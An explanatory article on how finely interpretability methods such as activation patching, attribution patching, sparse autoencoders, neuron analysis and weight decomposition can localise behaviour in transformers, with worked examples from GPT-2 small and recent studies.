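# Resolution limits of attribution and activation patching in neural networks

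## What does it mean for a localisation method to have a resolution?

Activation patching and attribution patching are two methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it arrives at an output. Researchers therefore change something inside the network, run it again and record how much the output changes. They repeat this over many parts to map their effects. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

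The resolution of a localisation method is how fine a distinction its results preserve. Some methods measure many units together, some average over many inputs, and some replace the experiment with an estimate that takes less compute. Any of these can merge two effects that are separate in the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token. A token's place in the text is its token position.

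Between input and output the model keeps a list of numbers for each position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that serves as the standard laboratory animal of this research, each list has 768 numbers. Together these lists form the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the tokens and their positions and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

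x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block moves information between positions through several attention heads. Each head computes how strongly a position draws on each earlier position and carries a transformed version of that information across. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds its own fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number.

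GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 heads in all, and about 37,000 neurons. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. An activation is the value that some part of the network has for a particular input. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can change separately: a whole layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of the stream's numbers.

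### Activation patching, step by step

The running example is a grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt reads "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to ...", and the next word should be "Bob", the indirect object, and not "Alice", the subject, whose name has appeared twice. The score is the logit difference, logit(Bob) − logit(Alice), which is positive when the model ranks the right name higher. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model and task. The lower figure probably comes from stricter scoring, since a model can rank Bob above Alice and still rank a word like "the" above both.

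Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this score to the alternatives for two reasons. First, a component that raises the logits of both names equally, for instance one that only detects that a name should come next, cancels out of the difference. Second, the score is roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component's contribution stays about the same whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

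The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Clean run: give the model the prompt above and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it a second prompt that differs in one detail. Here the second "Alice" becomes "Bob", so that the right answer is now "Alice". Scored as before, as logit(Bob) − logit(Alice), the result turns negative.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its value from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
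4. Compare the patched score with the other two scores, then repeat from step 3 for the next component.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library built for such experiments, carries this out on eight prompts of the indirect-object type. The average clean score is 3.55 and the corrupted score −3.55. The tutorial rescales each result as

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

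so that 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour completely. A patched score of 1.42, for example, gives (1.42 + 3.55) / 7.10 = 0.70. Values below 0 or above 1 can occur too.

Middling effects need careful interpretation. An effect of 0.5 corresponds to a patched score of zero, which a patch would also produce if it only destroyed the model's preference between the names. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, indiscriminate damage increases the logit difference. They advise also looking at the two logits individually.

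The sweep in the TransformerLens tutorial patches the residual stream at every layer and position, which takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs, and the result is sharply localised. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name matters (the second "Alice" in the running example), which is the only position where the clean and corrupted prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect jumps to the final position, where the model produces its answer. A finer sweep over single heads picks out a few of the 144. The full analysis by Wang and colleagues ends with 26 heads, including "Name Mover Heads", which copy the right name to the output, and "Negative Name Mover Heads", which make the model less likely to output it.

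Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that clean-to-corrupted patching finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, whereas corrupted-to-clean patching finds activations that are necessary for it.

### Gradients, attribution patching and image heatmaps

Activation patching requires one run of the model per component. That is practical for 144 heads, less so for 37,000 neurons, and even less so if each neuron is patched separately at each position. Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by using a gradient. If nudging one number inside the network by a tiny amount moves the output by three times that amount, the gradient with respect to that number is 3. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes this rate for every internal number at once.

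*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) uses these rates to estimate what patching would have found. For each number in a component, the method multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient from the corrupted run, then sums these products to estimate the component's effect. Two forward runs and one backward pass cover all components. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family with 48 layers, Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less computation than patching every head at every position. The method extrapolates linearly from a single point, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets out to diagnose and correct its errors.

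A heatmap is an effect map for an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures. It is laid over the input image, and the colour of each region shows how much that region contributed to a score, such as the score for "dog". Some methods compute the heatmap from the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Others, such as Grad-CAM, start from a late layer of the network, where a small grid of cells represents the whole image.

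### One form for all these measurements

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, puts these experiments on language models into a single equation, borrowed from fields that reconstruct a hidden object from indirect measurements:

y = Ax + w

In the equation y = Ax + w, x is the effect map, which lists the unknown effect of each component. Each experiment changes some components and returns one number, and y lists these numbers. A is the measurement matrix, in which each row records which components one experiment changed and by how much. Ax is what the experiments would return if effects added up, and w is everything this linear form misses.

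When each experiment patches one component, every row of A has a single 1, and each reading is one entry of x plus an error. When an experiment changes several components, the reading combines their effects. In Erramilli's example, an experimenter changes heads 2 and 5 with strengths a₂ and a₅. The linear part of the response is a₂x₂ + a₅x₅, and neither x₂ nor x₅ can be recovered from this sum alone. Experiments with different mixtures give more equations, which may be solvable together, depending on the assumptions.

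The term w is more awkward than ordinary measurement noise. For the case where x is the map of local, gradient-sized effects, Erramilli proves a bound on w with three parts. The first comes from the curvature of the network's response and grows with the size of the change. The second is error in the raw difference between two runs, which the method divides by the size of the change, so very small changes magnify it. The third is sampling error from using a limited set of prompts. An experimenter can therefore go wrong by making the change too large or too small. Each row of A is also a real intervention on a non-linear network, so choosing different experiments alters w along with A, whereas in a textbook problem the noise would stay the same.

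### Two heads that cancel

Suppose that two heads in one layer affect the logit difference by +3.0 and −2.9, that their effects add, and that the other heads in the layer do nothing. Patching each head separately gives the readings 3.0 and −2.9, two of the largest effects one could hope to find in a model whose whole clean score is about 3.5. Patching the whole layer corresponds to the row (1, 1), and the reading is

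1 × 3.0 + 1 × (−2.9) = +0.1.

Patching the whole layer gives an effect of +0.1, so the layer looks inactive. Two heads with effects of 0.1 and 0, or of 50 and −49.9, would give the same result, and repeating the layer experiment would not distinguish between these cases. Patching the first head alone would, because it gives 3.0 and the second head's effect of −2.9 follows by subtraction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units and moving to finer ones, which is sensible because it saves compute, but a researcher who refined only where the coarse results showed an effect would never patch this layer's heads separately.

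The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.0 raises the logit difference on the indirect-object task, while head 10.7, in the same layer, lowers it. In the TransformerLens tutorial, attention layer 10 as a whole lowers the logit difference. The layer-level map is correct about the layer's total effect, but it does not show that the layer contains a helpful head.

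With activation patching, the sum is only approximate, because later parts of the network respond non-linearly to what the two heads add. With attribution patching, as Nanda points out, a layer's attribution is exactly the sum of its heads' attributions, so opposite values cancel completely.

### Resolution, blur and artefact

The resolution of a localisation method is the smallest difference in location at which it can tell two effects apart. A location is a place in the network, such as a head or token position, or, for a heatmap, a place in the image. Layer patching in the example has a resolution of one layer, so it cannot separate the effects of two heads in the same layer.

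Each component has a column in the matrix A, which lists how strongly each experiment changed that component. If two components have identical columns, because the experimenter always changed them together and equally, the data determine only the sum of their effects. Different columns are not enough to separate the components if the error in w is as large as their effects. The number of entries in a map does not determine its resolution either, because the entries may not be independent. A common design of image classifier reduces a picture of 224 × 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. A heatmap made from that grid and stretched back over the picture has about 50,000 coloured pixels but only 49 independent values.

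Blur is any pooling, averaging or approximation that mixes the effects of distinct units in one reading, which removes real detail. An artefact is false detail in a map that comes from the method and not from the network. Blur can lead to an artefact. Erramilli built a test system with known effects and, in the fitting data, gave an inert component the same on-and-off pattern as a component that mattered. Either component then explained the data equally well, so a procedure that has to name one may name the wrong one and still produce a map that looks sharp.

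### Where blur comes from

The blur in the two-head example comes from the choice of unit, and using smaller units does not always remove it. Erramilli treats the choice of units as a hypothesis about the network, since a mechanism that sits in a few units under one description can look spread out under another. Zhang and colleagues describe networks that represent more features than they have neurons, so that even a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

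Averaging over prompts loses detail that finer units cannot recover. The clean score of 3.55 in the TransformerLens tutorial is a mean over eight very similar prompts whose individual scores range from 1.72 to 5.77. An effect map averaged over prompts can hide similar variation. If two types of prompt rely on different heads, the average shows both sets of heads at reduced strength and, as Erramilli notes, may describe neither mechanism accurately.

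An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of changing several components and the sum of their separate effects. Experiments that change one component at a time never measure the joint effect, so their maps cannot show interactions. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. Patching these heads one at a time in an intact model makes them look less important than they are.

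Attribution patching is approximate even when the unit is right and there is only one prompt. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient at the corrupted run, but the patch moves the activation a finite distance, and the gradient may change over that distance.

In image models, the feature grid limits resolution. On a 7 × 7 grid over a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so two small objects inside one square share a single value, even if the software smooths the colours when it draws the heatmap.

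## What sets the smallest unit that patching can separate?

An image classifier's architecture fixes its 7 × 7 grid, but in a transformer the experimenter sets the grid by choosing what to patch as one component. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the experimenter can patch the residual stream at 180 combinations of layer and position, as the TransformerLens tutorial did, or patch 2,160 combinations of head and position or about 550,000 of neuron and position. Researchers have also built units that the architecture does not supply, such as learned directions in activation space and pieces of weight matrices. A smaller unit helps only if it matches something the network computes with. Otherwise, the finer grid splits a mechanism into parts that don't correspond to how it works.

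### A residual-stream patch carries everything upstream

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any position is a running total. In GPT-2 small, the stream before layer 8 is the sum of the initial encoding, 96 head outputs and 8 MLP outputs. Patching the stream at one position replaces all 105 terms at once, including information that earlier heads copied from other positions. A large effect shows that, at this depth, the position holds information that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use. It does not show which of the 105 terms matters, or that layer 8 itself uses the information.

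If the two prompts differ in a single token, patching the residual stream at that token before layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. The effect is exactly 1 in any network, so it gives no information about mechanism. The effect can also be close to 1 at the next few layers just because the stream carries the same information forward. High values across several layers therefore don't show that each layer contains a relevant mechanism, and the useful part of a patching map is where the values change. For example, the jump around layers 7 and 8 in the TransformerLens tutorial narrows the search to the heads at that depth that carry information to the final position.

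### Heads, and the routes between them

Patching the output of one attention or MLP block replaces only what that block adds. A clear effect shows that something in the block matters at that position, but a weak effect proves little because opposing heads can cancel, as in layer 10. Patching a single head separates such a pair. A clear effect then shows that the head wrote something different in the two runs and that the difference changes the answer. It does not show how, because every later layer can use the head's output and the measured effect is a total over all routes to the model's output.

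Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the indirect-object task, separates these routes. The experimenter picks a sending head and a receiver (a later input in the network), then proceeds as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt of interest and on a second prompt, and save the activations of both.
2. Run the first prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its saved value from the first prompt, and record the input that now reaches the receiver.
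3. Run the first prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Measure the change in the logit difference.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, the result is the sender's direct effect. Suppose that patching a head in layer 5 changes the logit difference by 1.5 with ordinary patching, but by only 0.4 with all other heads held fixed. Then about 1.1 of the effect travels through later heads. Repeating the procedure with each later head as receiver shows which heads carry this part of the effect, though the parts may not add up exactly because later layers respond non-linearly.

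Wang and colleagues worked backwards in this way. With the final stream as receiver, they found the Name Mover Heads, which write the answer directly. They then took the Name Movers' queries as receiver. A head's query is the part of its input that determines which positions it draws on. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) stood out, and they affect the answer mainly by steering the Name Movers away from the repeated name. An ordinary head-level map shows large effects for both groups but does not show that one acts through the other.

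Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so their direct effects can pass through an MLP. There are also many more pairs of heads to test than single heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

### Neurons and superposition

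A neuron is the smallest unit of activation that the architecture defines. Patching one changes a single number. A clear effect shows that this number matters on this prompt, but not what the neuron does in general. Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

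The leading explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n exactly orthogonal directions, but for many more nearly orthogonal ones.

The smallest example has three concepts and two neurons. The concepts point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. If only the second concept is present, the neurons take the values −0.5 and 0.87. A later layer can measure each concept by taking the dot product of these values with the concept's direction, which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, since those concepts are absent. They do little harm if a later non-linear step sets negative values to zero and the concepts rarely occur together.

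Setting only the first neuron to zero lowers the second concept's score from 1 to 0.75, and setting only the second neuron to zero lowers it from 1 to 0.25. The neuron-level map therefore shows two contributions, 0.25 and 0.75, for what the later layer uses as a single variable. Both neurons also contribute to other concepts on other prompts. The map's units are finer than those of the coarse map it replaced, but they don't match the concepts the network uses.

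Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. The same essay points out that a network with no more features than neurons could still rotate those features so that none lines up with a single neuron. A network could also represent features non-linearly.

### Learned features and what they leave out

If concepts are directions, an experimenter can try to learn the directions and patch along them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary:

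activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + e

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and training pushes most of these strengths to zero. The remainder e is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce. To patch one feature, the experimenter adds (f in the clean run − f in the corrupted run) × d to the corrupted activation. A clear effect shows that moving the activation along this direction by this amount changes the output, but not that the network itself uses the direction as a unit.

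A map over sparse autoencoder (SAE) features assigns nothing to the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, unless the experimenter adds that remainder as one more component, with no description. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the best SAE reconstructions of the time usually reduced a language model's next-word prediction to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits takes SAEs at several layers, which can make the damage worse. Bushnaq argued that papers hid this by reporting loss, the average prediction error, on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda largely agreed in their replies, though Nanda noted that the right scaling curve for converting loss into compute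 is hard to find. The estimate covers only the SAEs of 2024, but the point about the scale of measurement applies to any reconstruction.

### When the dictionary is finer than the network

Even if an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, its features might not be the ones the network uses. An SAE learns from activations, which contain structure that the rest of the network never uses. Three constructed cases show how a dictionary can learn the wrong features.

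In one example, activations lie along a curve that winds through ten dimensions, and an SAE with 500 features approximates the curve with 500 short segments. The network might instead use 100 directions, spaced more coarsely than the SAE's along most of the curve but much more finely on a few stretches that matter for its task. The SAE would then split most of the network's units across several features and merge the important ones.

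In another case, a network represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its later layers use colour and shape separately. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours one feature per object, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. Switching off the "blue square" feature removes colour and shape together, so patching these features, although they are finer units, cannot separate two effects that the network handles separately.

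In the last case, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the one direction in their ten-dimensional space that gives x². The other nine directions are by-products. The activations alone don't distinguish that direction, so a method that uses only them may return several others that look meaningful because they are all active when x² is computed.

If a dictionary splits one unit into ten features for ten kinds of context, each prompt activates only one of them. Each single-prompt patching map therefore looks sharply localised, but across many prompts the same mechanism seems to be ten different ones.

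Defenders of learned features can reply that a dictionary need not be trained on one layer in isolation. Transcoders, for example, learn to reproduce what an MLP block computes from its input, and other variants fit several layers together or penalise features that do not affect the output. These designs add the missing information about how the network uses an activation, although each would have to pass the three cases above. Another objection is to the proposal to study weights instead of activations. The weights of a classifier that separates A from B may describe its whole function, but a researcher who does not know what A and B are cannot tell from the weights whether the classifier is safe, because the meaning of A and B comes from the inputs, which are reflected in the activations.

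### Neurons reconsidered

Researchers became interested in neurons again in 2026, partly because they hoped to avoid using a second network, such as an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject. If they are right, sparsity is no longer a reason to prefer SAE features.

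*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further, arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. According to Cammarata, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V-shaped contour found in both images. Cammarata explains most other mixtures as the result of neurons gradually extending what they detect during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

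In the essay's experiments on image models, Cammarata trained an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions grouped related things rather than unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If that holds generally, a neuron is a reasonable unit to patch at every size, but how finely it can separate things depends on the size of the network.

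How far the 90% figure can be trusted depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the share changes with how many weak activations are counted. One neuron, for example, activates most strongly on the Titanic but weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the larger jump, from 1.7% to 90%, is not a like-for-like comparison. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and still sees several of its examples as polysemantic.

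Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested something closer to what patching measures. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, so patching a neuron on a single prompt usually changes one concept. A neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the token "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. The effect of patching one neuron may therefore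 be small even when that neuron is involved in the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, which gave them the kind of downstream information needed in the x² example. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some were truly polysemantic.

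A map of a model can be long even when its units are clean. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share kept under their rule is about 18%, rather than 7.8%, once the count includes an expert that is always active. These figures suggest that a neuron-level map of a large model has to rank a great many real contributors, although they concern text in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found.

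Neurons are also useful for steering a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the output vectors of selected neurons did this about as well as trained methods, without any training. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Weights as units

Another way to address the dictionary problem is to decompose the network's weights, the fixed numbers set by training, which contain its whole computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the goal of finding parameter components that sum to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input. Because the components must sum to the original weights, they should leave no remainder like the one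 an SAE leaves. Adding components just because the activations vary would not help meet these conditions, so the approach may also avoid splitting one feature into many.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) applies a new version of parameter decomposition to a small language model. The method, called adversarial parameter decomposition by the researchers' company, Goodfire, breaks the weights into subcomponents that each carry out a small part of the computation. The experimenter removes subcomponents and checks whether the output is preserved. The adversarial part of the procedure searches for removals that would show that a subcomponent was wrongly judged unimportant. The researchers found this search important for identifying which subcomponents matter, and they conclude that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.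 The method also handles attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have struggled.

Weight units have a resolution limit too. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant doubted that the method could separate circuits in the same layer that are all active at nearly every position of every prompt. This is another case of the identical-columns problem, because if two units are always in use together, no input shows what either does alone. The evidence for weight units also comes only from small or unusual models so far. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied transformers trained to have few non-zero weights, not ordinary ones, and found that 12 to 31% of single weights have one short description of their use.

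Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream, where the need is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. One argument for this is that adversarial parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, neurons are sensible units to patch, but single residual stream coordinates are not.

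### One detector in two sets of units

These disputes are hard to settle in trained models because nobody knows the correct units. Erramilli therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a working transformer and labels the directions in its residual stream with the program's variables. Two of the compiled programs detect an A followed immediately by a B in sequences of the symbols A, B and C. A third reports a property of the current token and serves as a control. Erramilli ran all 243 possible sequences, which gave 1,215 positions to predict, and described each program in two sets of units. The full set contains every variable, including the "A followed by B" detector. The restricted set leaves out this detector and has separate units for the previous and current tokens.

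An additive model, which gives each unit its own effect and sums them, fits the detector perfectly with the full set but explains only about half of the variance with the restricted set. Adding products of pairs of units restores the perfect fit and identifies the right pair, "previous token is A" times "current token is B". The additive model fits the control perfectly with both sets.

The figure of one half follows from arithmetic. Let a be 1 when the previous token is A and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the current token is B and 0 otherwise. The detector is the product ab. If the three symbols are equally likely and each token is independent of its neighbours, ab equals 1 one time in nine, so its variance is 8/81. The best additive prediction is a/3 + b/3 − 1/9, which gives 5/9 when both tokens match the pattern and 2/9 when only one does. The error is (a − 1/3)(b − 1/3). Its variance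 is 4/81, which is half of the total and cannot be reduced with more data.

Erramilli then tested whether the output depends on the detector. Deleting the detector's units from the final residual stream lowered the output's R² (1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than guessing the average) from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one program and −0.51 in the other. Writing back a detector that the additive model rebuilt from the restricted units raised R² to only about 0.55, while the version with pair terms restored it to 1.00. Both tests concern the last step before the output, so they do not show that the rebuilt detector would still work if more layers followed.

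In the program that stores its detector as a pair of True and False units, the additive model scored 0.93 at reconstructing the units but restored little more than half of the output. It was right at the many positions without the pattern and wrong at the rare ones with it. The value of −0.51 is an artefact, because deleting both True and False creates a state that never occurs in normal running. The choice of units therefore determines more than a map's resolution, since the same computation is a single entry in one set of units and, in the other, a joint effect that no list of separate effects contains.

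## What detail is lost by averaging over prompts, positions and layers?

Even with well-chosen units, most published effect maps combine many measurements into each value. Researchers average over prompts to remove the quirks of a single sentence. They sum over token positions to get one number per head, and they sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once because patching a single layer has too little effect. Each step makes the map easier to read but may mix effects that are separate in the network.

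### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts can blend two mechanisms. Suppose a model handles two types of prompt differently. Head P contributes most on type 1, head Q contributes most on type 2, and head R helps slightly on type 1 and hurts slightly on type 2.

| Head | Effect on type 1 | Effect on type 2 | Average, half of each type | Average, 90% type 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
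| P | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| R | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |

In the even mixture, P and Q each get 0.40, the same as if they contributed equally on every prompt, and R disappears from the average. In the 90% mixture, a researcher who ignores effects below 0.1 would discard Q, which accounts for most of the effect on a tenth of the prompts. A larger sample doesn't help, because the mean converges to the same values. The missing detail is in the readings for individual prompts, which a researcher has before averaging, so checking their spread needs no extra runs.

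The same problem affects automatic circuit discovery. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, represented as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each edge is one node's contribution to the input of a later node. The usual methods score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the top-ranked edges. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone matches the full model's logit difference and 0 if it does no better than a model whose edges all carry values from a different prompt.

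Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks to see whether faithfulness would reveal the mixture. The tasks were addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, where the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. This circuit was mostly a union of two circuits, although its scores made it look like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

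Researchers are unlikely to average over clearly different tasks by accident, but they may average over variants of one task that rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each. Across three models, they then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, testing each circuit on the other variant. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, the faithfulness of a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

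Tracing prompts one at a time avoids averaging over them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier components made each attention head attend where it did on a single prompt. On the indirect-object task, the traces from GPT-2 small fall into clusters that depend on the order of the two names, while the clusters from Pythia-160M, another small model, depend more on details of wording. The same heads receive different signals in different clusters, where a signal is one component's contribution along one direction that the head reads. A head-level map could therefore look the same for two prompts that the model handles differently, even without any averaging.

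Rai and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs less computation: grouping the prompts before averaging. They represent each prompt by its list of important edges, cluster the lists and run circuit discovery separately on each cluster. This completely separated the deliberately mixed tasks. It also put the two variants in different clusters for all seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. However, only four of those pairs showed a clear split, with each circuit explaining a different variant. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The clustering also relies on gradient-based scores for single prompts, so errors in those scores affect the groups.

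### When different circuits are the same mechanism

Splitting the prompts more finely also carries a risk, because the circuits found for two groups of prompts can differ even when the model does the same thing in both. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task that needs only copying. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran circuit discovery three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

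The differences between the circuits look meaningful. In the four larger models, circuits were larger for rare tokens than for common ones. Two circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the shares of edges in common were 0.385 and 0.366 respectively, a statistically reliable difference.

However, most of the variation was already there when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the same extraction with fresh tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a band, yet circuits from one run worked about equally well on test data from another. The researchers then took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band where the edges came from. Edges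 that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several routes can do the same job, so small differences in the input determine which edges survive when a method deletes them one by one.

A null result like this is only informative if the tests could have found a real difference. To check, they trained small transformers on a task where a cue token determines whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six models where switching off different components broke different rules, the same procedure found circuits for the two rules that shared few edges. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

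The result also depends on how finely the test separates a circuit's edges. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. A source-level test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as the common practice, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 in the edge-level test and 0.85 higher in the source-level test. The source-level test made a badly incomplete circuit look almost complete because it let information through on edges that the discovery method had not selected.

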